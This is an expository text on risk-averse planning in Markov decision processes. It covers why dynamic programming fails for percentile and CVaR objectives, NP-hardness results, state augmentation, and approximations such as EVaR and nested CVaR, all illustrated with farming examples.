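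To get a valid bound, the farmer can use a stricter level in each state. Splitting the 0.15 equally between the two pests leaves 0.075 for each, and at that level both are worth 0. The resulting guarantee of 0 is valid but well below the 5 that the farmer could have guaranteed. Robust planning, which prepares for the worst plausible model, has the same trade-off.

### Which objectives fit dynamic programming?

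Benyamine and colleagues set out to find every objective for which the recursion gives the right answer. Their framework, the ambiguity-averse MDP, is an ordinary MDP with a distribution f over transition models in place of a single model. The objective is

Risk( ρ(π, P) ),

where Risk can be any risk measure. One first computes the expected return under each model and then applies the risk measure to the results. With the worst case as the risk measure, this is a robust MDP, and with the best case it is an optimistic one. With the mean, it is a multi-model MDP, which looks for the policy with the highest average performance across models. With VaR, it is the epistemic percentile criterion. The table below follows their summary, with the answer for a fixed model before the slash and the answer for a redrawn model after it.

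| Problem | Risk measure | Bellman equations hold | Some stationary policy is optimal | Solvable in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | mean, single model | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Robust MDP | worst case | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Optimistic MDP | best case | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Multi-model MDP | mean | no / yes | unmarked / yes | NP-hard / yes |
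| Percentile criterion | VaR | no / no | no / no | NP-hard / NP-hard |

The robust and optimistic rows assume a convex, rectangular ambiguity set. "Polynomial time" means polynomial for a fixed discount factor. Multi-model MDPs are easy when the model is redrawn because the farmer can replace f with the average model and solve an ordinary MDP. Benyamine and colleagues put a question mark where the table has "unmarked", but their discussion includes multi-model MDPs with a fixed model among the problems that require history-dependent policies.

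History helps because past outcomes can show which model is correct. Suppose that exactly one of two pesticides works against the local pests, and the farmer considers each equally likely to work. Every season starts in the same state, a success earns 1, and γ is 0.9. A stationary policy has to use the same probabilities every season, so the best return it can guarantee at α = 0.05 is 5, by tossing a coin each time. A farmer who tries the first pesticide and switches if it fails loses at most one season. The expected return is then 10 if the first pesticide works and 9 if the second does, so this policy guarantees 9.

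Tossing a coin to decide which pesticide to try first does even better, since the expected return becomes 9.5 under both models. Xia and Pan showed that randomising is unnecessary in the aleatory problem, but here it can raise the guarantee because ρ averages over the coin toss before the farmer takes the percentile.

### Two theorems about what is possible

For a policy that takes action a in state s, the candidate Bellman equation is

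v(s) = Risk( r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the risk measure applies to the unknown P. Benyamine and colleagues consider two conditions. One is that the true values of every stationary policy satisfy this equation. The other is that the optimal values satisfy the version with a maximum over policies. (They allow randomised policies and rewards that depend on the next state, which changes nothing essential.)

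Each condition must hold for every MDP with any finite sets of states and actions, any rewards and any γ below 1. The support of the distribution f must be convex, so that any mixture of two plausible models is also plausible. The transition probabilities in different states must also be independent, which Benyamine and colleagues call a product structure. These restrictions on f make the conditions easier to meet because fewer MDPs can violate them. Without these restrictions, even the worst-case objective would fail.

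If a monotone and translation-invariant measure meets both conditions, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Value iteration and policy iteration then find it, with an error bound that shrinks by a factor of γ each iteration. The recursion converges for any monotone and translation-invariant measure, including VaR, but it may converge to the wrong value if the measure doesn't meet both conditions.

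Their main theorem assumes that the risk measure is law invariant, monotone and not constant. If the model is fixed, only the worst case and the best case meet either condition. If the model is redrawn, the mean is the only other measure that does. So dynamic programming over the ordinary states is compatible only with robust and optimistic objectives, and with risk-neutral ones if the model is redrawn.

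A companion theorem replaces monotonicity with continuity. The measure must give nearly the same value to two distributions when the average gap between their quantiles (the Wasserstein-1 distance) is small. With continuity, law invariance and the exclusion of constants, no measure works for a fixed model, and only the mean works for a redrawn one. The worst and best cases are excluded because they are not continuous. For example, a disaster with a probability of one in a billion hardly changes the quantiles on average but can make the worst case much worse.

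VaR is monotone but not continuous in this sense, so only the main theorem excludes it. CVaR, ERM and EVaR are monotone and continuous, so either theorem excludes them. Using one measure for the objective and another in the recursion doesn't help, because Benyamine and colleagues prove that the two must be the same if the recursion gives the right values throughout their class. So no stricter level for the state-by-state percentile would turn Lobo and colleagues' lower bound into the exact VaR in every MDP.

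ERM is excluded here, although Kupper and Schachermayer found that the entropic family was the only one not ruled out in the aleatory problem. In the two-pest example with β = 0.1, the ERM is 8.41 for each pest separately, so the recursion gives 8.41, but the ERM of the average harvest is 8.74. The two values differ because each pest appears in half of all seasons and so contributes half of its harvest to the average, and halving an amount changes the β that applies to it, just as discounting did in the aleatory case. The farmer could correct for discounting by lowering β by a known factor at every step, but here the factor is the probability of reaching the state, which depends on earlier actions and usually on the unknown model as well.

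### How the proof works

Most of the proof rests on one small MDP with a single action, so that there is nothing to choose and the two conditions coincide. The process moves left with probability Z and right with probability 1 − Z. The expected return is X from the left state and Y from the right one, and X, Y and Z are unknown and independent. No run visits an uncertain state twice, so it makes no difference whether the model is fixed or redrawn. The Bellman equation then requires

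Risk( γ(ZX + (1 − Z)Y) ) = Risk( γ(Z · Risk(X) + (1 − Z) · Risk(Y)) ).

By putting constants into this equation, Benyamine and colleagues show that the risk of a known amount must be that amount. With Z = 1 the equation becomes Risk(γX) = γ · Risk(X), which is positive homogeneity and already excludes ERM. With Z = 1/2 it gives

Risk(X + Y) = Risk(X) + Risk(Y) for independent X and Y.

This excludes CVaR and VaR. For instance, if X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 10, the 15th percentile of each is 1.5, but the 15th percentile of their sum is about 5.5, not 3.

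The next step uses a 2024 representation theorem by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz. It shows that a monotone, law-invariant measure that has this additivity and leaves constants unchanged must be a weighted average of ERMs with different values of β, ranging from −∞ (the best case) to +∞ (the worst case). The theorem covers all bounded random quantities, but the Bellman conditions only restrict those with convex support. To handle the rest, Benyamine and colleagues add independent uniform noise, which fills the gaps in the support, and then subtract the risk of the noise.

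Positive homogeneity then rules out almost all of these ERMs. Doubling every amount has the same effect as doubling every β and then doubling the result, so the weights must stay the same when every β doubles. Any weight between β = 1 and β = 2 would therefore recur between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on, making the total weight infinite. Only β = 0 and the two infinite values can have weight, which leaves mixtures of the mean, the worst case and the best case.

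The equation for the small MDP excludes genuine mixtures. With Y = 0, it implies that Risk(ZX) = Risk(Z) · Risk(X) for independent, nonnegative X and Z. A measure that is half the mean and half the worst case violates this when X and Z are uniform between 0 and 1. Each has a risk of 1/4, so the product is 1/16, but ZX has a mean of 1/4 and a worst case of 0, so its risk is 1/8. Solving the equations for general weights shows that one of the three must have all the weight. The fertile field example then eliminates the mean for a fixed model.

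The theorem for continuous measures has a shorter proof. Additivity and positive homogeneity imply that the average of n independent copies of X has the same risk as X. As n grows, this average approaches the constant E(X), so by continuity the risk of X must equal E(X). For a fixed model, the fertile field example again rules out the mean.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

The Bellman equation fails here, and for general distributions over models, there is almost certainly no other efficient algorithm. The example of a farm shows why.

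Suppose a farmer decides each week for 50 weeks whether to spray a pest. The pest belongs to one of many equally likely strains, and each strain dies if the farmer makes any one of a few specific choices. For example, one strain might die if the farmer sprays in week 2, doesn't spray in week 5, or sprays in week 9. If the pest dies, the farm earns a reward of 1 and the season ends. If it survives all 50 weeks, the farm earns nothing. Rewards are not discounted.

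If the farmer knew the strain, one correct decision would be enough. Otherwise, the farmer needs a schedule that kills as many strains as possible. Watching the field doesn't help, because until the season ends the farmer sees only that the pest is still alive. There are 2⁵⁰ schedules, or about 10¹⁵. The average return over strains is the share of strains that the schedule kills. Maximising it is the maximum satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem of setting yes-or-no variables to meet as many requirements as possible.

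The percentile criterion is no easier. Suppose there is also a strain that nothing can kill, with a probability of exactly 0.05. At α = 0.05, this strain accounts for all the allowed probability of failure, so the farmer can guarantee a return of 1 with probability 0.95 only if some schedule kills every other strain. Deciding whether such a schedule exists is the satisfiability problem, which is also NP-hard.

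Working backwards fails because the best choice in week 9 depends on which strains the actions in the first eight weeks would have killed. If the strain were redrawn every week, the farmer could maximise the mean by choosing, for each week separately, the action that kills more strains.

This construction needs many strains. Benyamine and colleagues cite Le Tallec's 2007 thesis, which proved that maximising the mean is NP-hard even with two equally likely models, and a 2019 paper by Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch, which proved the same for discounted returns. For the percentile criterion they cite Delage and Mannor's 2010 article, whose result is about general distributions. The spraying example also requires the states to be linked, since the same strain determines what happens every week, whereas the theorems above assume independent states. Those theorems show that the Bellman equation fails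 even with independence, but not that the problem is then NP-hard.

The difficulty comes from uncertain transitions. If the farmer knows the transition probabilities and is unsure only of the rewards, such as the price of the crop, a policy's expected return is linear in those rewards. Its average over models therefore equals its return under the average rewards, which ordinary planning can maximise.

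NP-hardness means that no algorithm can solve every instance exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. This limit concerns the hardest instances as problems grow. A farmer whose problem has a dozen states and a handful of plausible models may well find the best policy by exhaustive search or with an optimisation solver. Some larger problems may have a structure that makes them easy to solve, and a method that doesn't guarantee the best policy may still find a good one.

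Although searching through the policies is hard, evaluating a policy that the farmer already has is easy. Given 1,000 models sampled from f, the farmer can compute the expected return of a stationary policy under each one by solving a system of linear equations, and then take the 5th percentile of those returns.

For the percentile criterion in general, even rough approximation can be intractable, although many particular problems can be approximated. If the farmer in the spraying example must commit to a single schedule, without randomizing, the best guarantee is either 1 or 0. An algorithm that always achieved at least half of the best possible guarantee would therefore reveal whether a schedule that kills all the other strains exists, which is NP-hard to decide.

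### Ways out

Benyamine and colleagues point out that their theorems apply to recursions with one value per ordinary state and to law-invariant measures. A farmer can stay within these limits, plan for the worst case, and still use all the standard algorithms. Each alternative they name gives up something else.

One option is to add information to the state, as researchers have done for aleatory risk. For the fertile field, the number of seasons it has survived would be enough. Another is to drop law invariance and apply a risk measure at every step, which restores a recursion over the ordinary states but gives a number that is harder to interpret. They also suggest computing several risk measures together, since a group of them might satisfy a joint recursion even if none does alone. Distributional reinforcement learning offers a precedent, because the mean and variance can be computed together.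 They leave this idea to future work for uncertain models.

The remaining option is to improve the policy directly, without a recursion. Gradient search, for instance, only requires estimates of how the objective changes with the policy. Benyamine and colleagues warn that the lack of an optimal stationary policy may be a problem in practice. In the example with two pesticides, a search limited to stationary policies cannot guarantee more than 5, while a farmer who remembers the first season's result can guarantee 9.5.

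## Can adding information to the state make dynamic programming work again?

Suppose again that the farmer knows every transition probability, so that only luck is uncertain. On the farm with two crops, the best late crop depended on what the early crop had earned, and the state of the field did not show this. The farmer can add to the state either the reward still needed to reach a target or the probability of failure that is still tolerable. Either number makes dynamic programming work for VaR. For CVaR, tracking the reward works, but a widely used algorithm that tracks the risk level can give wrong answers.

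### Fixing a target first

The farmer can fix a guarantee y first and look for the policy least likely to miss it, instead of searching for the highest y directly. The probability of missing y is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the season ends below y and 0 otherwise. Means have the tower property, so the farmer can work backwards if the state includes the remaining goal λ, the amount still needed to reach y.

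At the start of the season λ equals y. A reward r changes it to (λ − r)/γ, where the division by γ allows for the discount on later rewards. If Mₜ(s, λ) is the lowest achievable probability of missing the target from state s at step t, then

Mₜ(s, λ) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Mₜ₊₁(s′, (λ − r)/γ),

where r is the reward for the move from s to s′. After the last step, M is 1 if λ is still positive and 0 otherwise.

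In the two-crop example, the farmer starts with the late crop. The safe variety earns 2, and the risky one earns 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 5 otherwise.

| Amount still needed | Best late crop | Probability of missing the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | safe | 0 |
| more than 2, up to 10 | risky | 0.4 |
| more than 10 | either | 1 |

The farmer's target for the whole season is now 10. If the early crop earns nothing, the farmer plants the risky variety and misses the target with probability 0.4. If the early crop earns 10, the farmer has already met the target and plants the safe variety. Each case has probability 0.5, so the farmer misses the target with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Any target above 10 and up to 12 is out of reach if the early crop earns nothing and certain if it earns 10, so the farmer misses it with probability 0.5. At α = 0.25 the answer is therefore 10.

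The same table gives the best guarantee at other risk levels: 2 at α = 0.1, 12 at α = 0.5 and 20 at α = 0.7. Since a higher target is never easier to reach, the farmer can find the right target by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, which takes about ten tries for a thousand candidates.

Fixing the target also removes the time inconsistency. A farmer who recomputes the VaR at α = 0.25 after a failed early crop abandons the plan, but one who keeps aiming for 10 has no reason to, because the plan that minimises the probability of missing 10 at the start still minimises it halfway through. However, this objective can't help the farmer choose once the target is out of reach. With a target of 12 and an early crop of 0, both varieties are certain to miss, so the farmer needs another rule, such as maximising expected profit.

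### How large the table gets

An ordinary backward pass over 50 steps, 10 states and 10 actions takes about 50,000 multiplications. If every reward is a whole number between 0 and 100, the total reward over the season can take 5,001 values, and a pass that also tracks the remaining goal takes about 250 million multiplications, which a laptop can still handle.

Other rewards can produce many more distinct totals. Ten different reward values over 20 steps can produce about 10 million totals without discounting, because only the number of times each value occurs matters. With discounting, the order also matters, and there can be 10²⁰ totals, one for each sequence of rewards. Xia and Pan warn that the number of targets can grow exponentially with the length of the season, making it infeasible to try them all.

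No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in general. Suppose the farmer can accept or refuse one gamble each week. Gamble i adds vᵢ to the season's return, but with a small probability pᵢ it ruins the farm and ends the season. The farmer can guarantee the sum of the accepted gains as long as the overall probability of ruin is at most α. Choosing the most valuable gambles within this risk limit is like packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, which is the NP-hard knapsack problem.

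Xu and Mannor's *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that maximising the probability of reaching a target is NP-hard, and gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for it. The algorithm's running time grows with the size of the numbers in the problem, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm's may depend only on how many digits they have. A farmer who counts a return of up to $100,000 in thousands needs 101 levels for the remaining goal, but counting in cents requires about ten million levels.

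Rounding the rewards therefore helps. If the farmer rounds each reward down to a multiple of $10, the total over 50 undiscounted steps falls by at most $500. The guarantee computed from the rounded rewards also holds for the true ones, and it is at most $500 below the best possible guarantee. Rounding doesn't help in the spraying problem with an unknown strain, because the rewards there are already 0 or 1.

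### Letting each policy set the next target

Xia and Pan propose a policy iteration that skips most targets. The farmer starts with any policy and uses its VaR as the first target. The farmer then works backwards to find the policy least likely to end the season at or below that target. If this probability is at most α, the new policy has a strictly higher VaR, which becomes the next target. If the probability is above α, no policy has a VaR above the target, so the farmer's current policy is optimal. (Xia and Pan use a slightly different threshold because they define VaR differently.) The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and the VaR rises every time the farmer switches policy.

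Suppose the search starts with the policy of always planting the safe variety, which has a VaR of 2. The lowest possible probability of ending at 2 or less is 0.2, and the farmer achieves it by planting the risky variety after an early 0. After an early 10, both varieties keep the total above 2. If the farmer happens to choose the risky one there as well, the VaR rises to 5. In the next round, the farmer must plant the safe variety after an early 10 to keep the probability of ending at 5 or less at 0.2, and the VaR rises to 10. Under every policy, the probability of ending at 10 or less is at least 0.5, so the search stops.

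In their experiments, Xia and Pan saved the most computing time on an easier problem, where the VaR is that of a single step's reward in the long run instead of the total reward. The farmer doesn't need to track a remaining goal there, because each reward can be compared with the target separately. With 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, policy iteration took 1,349 seconds, and they estimate that trying every target would have taken about 103 days.

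For total rewards, Xia and Pan compared their policy iteration algorithm with a value iteration method by Li, Zhong and Brandeau. The basic test problem had 50 steps, 10 states, 10 actions and whole-number rewards from 0 to 100, and they varied each of these in turn. Both algorithms took about the same time on average, but the running time of policy iteration varied much less, with a standard deviation about one fiftieth as large.

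### Targets for CVaR

The formula for CVaR already contains a target, the number z that maximises z − (1/α) · E( max(z − G, 0) ). For a fixed z, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below z. Bäuerle and Ott showed how to find this policy by dynamic programming on a state that also records the accumulated reward (*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, 2011). An outer search then finds the best z.

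At α = 0.25, the policy with the highest CVaR is to always plant the safe variety, which guarantees 2. At α = 0.5, the best policy is again to plant the risky variety only after an early 0. With z = 10, the safe variety leaves a shortfall of 8 after an early 0, while the risky one leaves a shortfall of 15 with probability 0.4, or 6 on average. After an early 10, the safe variety leaves no shortfall. The best policy's expected shortfall is 3, which gives a CVaR of 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. Always planting the safe variety gives a CVaR of 2, as does always planting the risky one.

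The outer search needs some care because the best policy changes with z. The best achievable value stays at 2 as z rises from 2 to about 6.7, then climbs to 4. A farmer who starts at z = 4 and tries small changes sees no improvement and keeps the safe variety. This could not happen with a single fixed policy, because the expression would then be concave in z.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out two practical weaknesses of Bäuerle and Ott's formulation. Every step earns a reward of 0 and only the final shortfall counts, so a learning algorithm gets no feedback until the end. In problems without a fixed end, value iteration also has to start from a carefully chosen, unbounded function, because from any bounded one it converges to 0 everywhere, whatever the rewards are.

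Their solution is to reward each step for reducing the shortfall. A step with reward r that starts with a remaining goal of λ earns

max(λ, 0) − max(λ − r, 0).

With a target of 10, an early crop that earns 10 gives a reward of 10, and one that earns nothing gives a reward of 0. If the early crop earns nothing and the risky variety then succeeds, the reward is 10, because the shortfall drops from 10 to 0. If the risky variety fails, the reward is −5, because the shortfall grows to 15. Profit beyond the target adds no reward. After discounting, these rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one, so the best policy stays the same. Value iteration now converges from any bounded initial guess.

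The remaining goal is continuous, so Muni and colleagues restrict it to a grid. Rounding it in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and rounding in the other gives an upper bound. Each bound is off by at most γ/((1 − γ)α) times the grid spacing. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this factor is 180. If rewards lie between −10 and 10, the farmer needs about 36,000 levels to guarantee an error below 1. The analysis assumes that all rewards have the same sign, which the farmer can arrange by subtracting a constant from each reward.

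### Sharing out the tolerated risk

Many researchers have preferred to track the risk level, because it always lies between 0 and 1. For VaR, this amounts to dividing up an allowance. At α = 0.25, the farmer can miss the target in a quarter of all seasons, and these failures don't have to be spread evenly. Hau and colleagues prove that

VaR_α(G) = sup over allowances a_s of { min over s of VaR_{a_s}(G | s) },

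where p_s is the probability of reaching state s and the allowances must satisfy Σ p_s · a_s ≤ α.

The best division on the farm allows 0.5 after an early 0 and nothing after an early 10, the same division that made the original plan time consistent. The risky variety then guarantees 10 after an early 0, and the safe one guarantees 12 after an early 10. The smaller guarantee, 10, is the correct answer. Step-by-step planning, which allows 0.25 in both cases, guarantees only 2.

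For longer problems, the farmer repeats this division at every step, with the current allowance as part of the state. An allowance of 1 means the farmer ignores all outcomes from that state. At α = 0.5, for instance, the farmer can ignore all seasons with an early 0 and guarantee 12.

The farmer chooses both the actions and the allowances to make the guarantee as large as possible. The order of the two choices therefore doesn't matter, and the farmer can pick the best action separately for each state and allowance. Li, Zhong and Brandeau published a recursion of this kind in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Their stated objective was the version of VaR used by Xia and Pan, but Hau and colleagues found that the recursion computes the version they use themselves.

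For VaR, both methods store the same information. The table for the late crop lists the lowest probability of missing each amount. We can also read it in reverse to find the highest amount guaranteed at each allowance, which is 2 for allowances below 0.4 and 10 for allowances from 0.4 up to 1.

### How the CVaR recursion goes wrong

CVaR has a similar formula, but with a minimum in place of the supremum:

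CVaR_α(G) = min over ζ of { Σ ζ_s · CVaR_{αζ_s/p_s}(G | s) }.

Here ζ_s is the share of the worst α fraction of outcomes that comes from state s. These outcomes are the worst αζ_s/p_s fraction of the outcomes in that state, so αζ_s cannot exceed p_s. The shares add up to 1, and taking the minimum over them gives the worst possible mix.

Pflug and Pichler proved this formula for a fixed policy. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, 2015) turned it into a planning method by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level, inside the formula's minimum. Hau and colleagues show with a small example that this step is invalid.

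A farmer's spring is dry or wet with equal probability. After a wet spring, the harvest is worth 10. After a dry spring, the farmer can abandon the field and earn 0, or replant. Replanting earns 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. The farmer wants to maximise CVaR at α = 0.5, the average outcome over the worst half of seasons.

If the farmer always replants after a dry spring, 20% of seasons lose 50, 50% earn 10 and 30% earn 100. The worst half is the 20% that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10, which average −14. If the farmer always abandons the field instead, the worst half is the dry springs, and the CVaR is 0. Randomising doesn't help, because the CVaR of a mixture of two policies is never higher than the better of their CVaRs. So the best possible CVaR is 0.

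The recursion instead evaluates each possible share ζ of dry springs in the worst half. The risk level after a dry spring is αζ/p = 0.5ζ/0.5 = ζ. Abandoning the field gives 10 − 10ζ. Replanting gives 10 − 60ζ for ζ up to 0.4, and 90ζ − 50 above that.

| Share ζ of dry springs | Replant | Abandon | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
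| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The true CVaR of each policy is the lowest number in its column, −14 or 0, and the farmer picks the policy with 0. The recursion instead takes the better action in each row and then the lowest result, which is 4, a value no policy achieves. A finer grid of risk levels would not help, because 4 is the exact solution of the recursion.

The recursion swaps a maximum and a minimum. The farmer actually chooses an action first, and that choice determines which seasons make up the worst half. The recursion instead lets the farmer see the make-up of the worst half, ζ, before choosing. A real farmer can't observe ζ, because it describes the seasons only as a group. Seeing ζ first can only help the farmer, so the recursion can overestimate the value but never underestimate it. The usual theorem for such swaps requires the objective to be concave in the policy, but CVaR is convex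 in it. This problem didn't arise for VaR, because both operations were maximisations.

The error can also lead to a bad policy. Hau and colleagues give a second example in which the recursion never selects the best action, which has a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.5. Instead, it computes a value of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0. Other versions of the example make the loss arbitrarily large. Several later papers had relied on the 2015 result, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

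Ni and Lai proposed a similar recursion for EVaR in 2022, but Hau and colleagues show that it is wrong even for a fixed policy. Suppose the first step determines whether a harvest is worth 1 or 0, with equal probability. At α = 0.75 the recursion gives 0.33, while the EVaR is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues derive a correct formula for evaluating a policy, but it also fails when used to choose actions.

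### No single policy for every risk level

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives a second explanation of the error for policies that depend on the risk level, which the dry spring also illustrates. Under the recursion's policy, the farmer replants if the risk level after a dry spring is above 0.6 and abandons the field otherwise. The worst mix in the table has ζ = 0.6, so the farmer enters every dry spring at level 0.6 and abandons the field.

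The worst half of the farmer's seasons are then all dry springs, so ζ should be 1. But at level 1 the policy is to replant, so the recursion uses the value 40 there instead of 0. It never combines ζ = 1 with abandoning the field, although that is what happens. Godbout and Durand prove that the value is correct if and only if some worst-case mix leads to risk levels at which the policy takes the actions it actually took. Otherwise, the value is too high. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets this condition, which is why the formula works for evaluating ordinary policies.

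Researchers had also hoped that one table of actions, indexed by state and risk level, would be optimal for every starting α. Godbout and Durand show that such a table need not exist. In Hau and colleagues' second example, the starting levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to level 0.5 in the same state, but the best policy for each takes a different action there. No algorithm can remove this conflict. A table does exist for any single starting level, so they recommend solving for a specific α.

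Tracking the reward avoids the conflict. The best action then depends on the state and the remaining goal, and α determines only the farmer's starting goal. Muni and colleagues therefore compute a single table and use it for all risk levels.

### Learning from experience

All these methods can also work without a known model. For VaR, the difficulty is the division of the allowance, since the farmer needs the transition probabilities to check that the allowances average to α. A different form of the recursion avoids this. Let q(s, a, u) be the best guarantee at risk level u after action a in state s. The farmer draws the next risk level u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

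q(s, a, α) = VaR_α( r + γ · max over a′ of q(S′, a′, u) ),

where the percentile runs over both the next state S′ and u. In the two-crop example, the quantity in brackets is 2, 10, 12 or 20, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Its VaR at α = 0.25 is 10, as it should be, although no single policy has this distribution of returns.

The farmer can estimate such a percentile from samples. After each observed move, the estimate rises by α times a small step if the sample is at or above it, and falls by (1 − α) times that step if the sample is below it. The estimate settles where a share α of the samples falls below it. Hau and co-authors published a Q-learning algorithm of this kind in 2024. According to Xia and Pan, the algorithm optimises the VaR of the discounted return and has proofs of global convergence.

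For CVaR, Muni and colleagues combine Q-learning with their redistributed rewards. The current remaining goal and the observed reward determine the next remaining goal, so one observed transition is enough to update the estimates for every remaining goal on the grid. The algorithm converges to the solution of the grid problem if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

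They tested it on a simulated robot that crosses a map with craters. Each move costs 1, entering a crater costs 10, and the robot sometimes slips in the wrong direction. With 5,000 levels for the remaining goal, Q-learning nearly matched value iteration with a known model at most risk levels. The two differed slightly for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot starts to take a longer, safer route. Q-learning took about 50,000 training iterations to converge. The experiments covered only small problems with explicit tables, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

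Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, ask how much data such planning needs. They also track the accumulated total and spread its effect over the steps. Their results cover measures of the form "minimum over θ of E( f_θ(total cost) )", which include CVaR. Suppose a simulator can draw a next state for any state and action, and each step costs between 0 and 1. For S states, A actions and T steps, the number of draws needed to come within ε of the best value is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

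S · A · T⁴ · L² / ε²,

where L bounds the slope of f_θ. Twice as many steps require up to 16 times as much data. For CVaR the slope is 1/α, so at α = 0.05 this general bound is 400 times as large as for a slope of 1. The bound doesn't apply to VaR. The probability of missing a target is the mean of a function that jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope has no limit.

### Why the full distribution is not enough

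Distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole distribution of returns, so it doesn't need the extra variable when the policy is fixed. The return from a state has the same distribution as the reward plus γ times the return from the random next state. For the policy of always planting the risky variety, working backwards from this relation gives the correct distribution for the whole season, and therefore the correct VaR of 5 at α = 0.25.

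The problem arises when the farmer uses these distributions to choose actions. The distributions for the late crop are correct but do not include what the early crop earned, so choosing by the 25th percentile again leads to the safe variety in every season.

Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik showing that the policies learned by several CVaR algorithms of this type need not be optimal for the risk of the total return, or for a nested measure that applies CVaR again at every step. These algorithms score each action by the CVaR of everything that follows, which ignores the rewards already collected. They also differ from a nested measure because they mix complete distributions from one step to the next, while a nested measure would reduce each distribution to a single number.

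Adding the accumulated reward to the state fixes this too. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires et al., 2025) uses such a state to optimise a broad class of objectives, including risk measures of the total return. On the farm, the agent would then keep separate distributions for a field whose early crop earned 0 and one whose early crop earned 10. If the season's target were 10, the agent would compare the varieties by their chance of earning the rest of the target, and plant the risky one only if the early crop had failed.

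## Can an easier risk measure replace the percentile?

Exact planning for a percentile or CVaR needs an enlarged state and sometimes a very large table. The farmer can avoid this by maximising a measure that is easier to plan for. If that measure never exceeds the VaR, as with EVaR, its value is still a valid percentile guarantee, though possibly a loose one.

### Where the bounds come from

The VaR depends on the probability that the return X is at most some level t. Petrik writes this probability as the mean of a step function, which is 1 if X is at most t and 0 otherwise. The mean of any function that never lies below the step is therefore an upper bound on this probability, which gives a lower bound on the VaR.

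CVaR comes from a ramp. For any z above t, the function max(z − X, 0)/(z − t) equals 1 at X = t, rises as X falls and reaches 0 at z. Comparing it with the step gives a case of Markov's inequality:

Pr(X ≤ t) ≤ E( max(z − X, 0) ) / (z − t).

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for t gives z − (1/α) · E( max(z − X, 0) ). The largest value of this expression over all z is the CVaR.

The Chernoff bound behind EVaR replaces the ramp with the exponential curve exp(β(t − X)), which also equals 1 at X = t and never lies below the step.

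For a normally distributed return at α = 0.05, the VaR is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, the CVaR 2.06 and the EVaR 2.45. The gap can be much wider when losses are rare, because the exponential curve rises steeply. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 2 with probability 0.02 and otherwise wins 1. At α = 0.5 the gamble has a VaR of 1 and a CVaR of 0.88, but its EVaR is about −0.01, as if the loss had a probability of 34%. Maximising EVaR therefore means choosing the sure 0 over a gamble that wins 98% of the time. Hau and colleagues say that EVaR is very close to CVaR in many settings, but that they know of no systematic analysis of the error.

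### Applying the measure at every step

Another approach is to apply CVaR at every step instead of once to the whole return. Ruszczyński developed these nested measures for MDPs in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010). For CVaR the recursion is

v*ₜ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α( v*ₜ₊₁(S′) ) },

where S′ is the random next state. This is the ordinary Bellman equation with CVaR in place of the mean, and it takes about as long to solve. In discounted problems without a fixed end, value iteration converges and some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal. The farmer also never has a reason to abandon the plan halfway through.

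The nested CVaR can be far from the CVaR of the return. Suppose each of two independent steps loses 1 with probability 0.1, and α = 0.1. The return is −2 with probability 0.01, −1 with probability 0.18 and 0 otherwise, so its VaR is −1 and its CVaR is −1.1. At the second step, the worst 10% of outcomes all lose 1, so the recursion gives −1. The first step adds another −1, so the nested CVaR is −2. With ten such steps, the VaR is −2, the CVaR is −2.85 and the nested CVaR is −10, a return that occurs on average once in ten billion runs.

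Nested CVaR at level α can also be higher than the percentile at level α, so it is not a safe lower bound on it. On the farm where an early and a late frost each strike with probability 0.2 and either one ruins a harvest worth 10, the VaR at α = 0.25 is 0. After a spring without frost, the worst quarter of outcomes is mostly late frosts and averages 2. At the first step, the worst quarter consists of early frosts, worth 0, and a few frost-free springs, worth 2, so the nested CVaR is 0.4. The farm earns less than that in 36% of seasons.

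The farmer can get a valid guarantee by using stricter levels at each step that add up to at most α. The probability that any step turns out worse than the value used in the recursion is then at most α. With 100 steps and α = 0.05, this leaves 0.0005 for each step, so the guarantee will often be very low.

The nested value is also hard to interpret because it depends on when the farmer learns the outcome, as in the earlier example of the two dry spells. Hau and colleagues cite work showing that this dependence can even make an agent prefer more variable returns.

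Without discounting, the nested value may not be finite. Suppose spraying costs 1 a day until a pest outbreak ends, which happens with probability 0.1 each day. The average total reward is −10, but nested CVaR at α = 0.1 is minus infinity, because each day it counts only the outcomes in which the outbreak continues.

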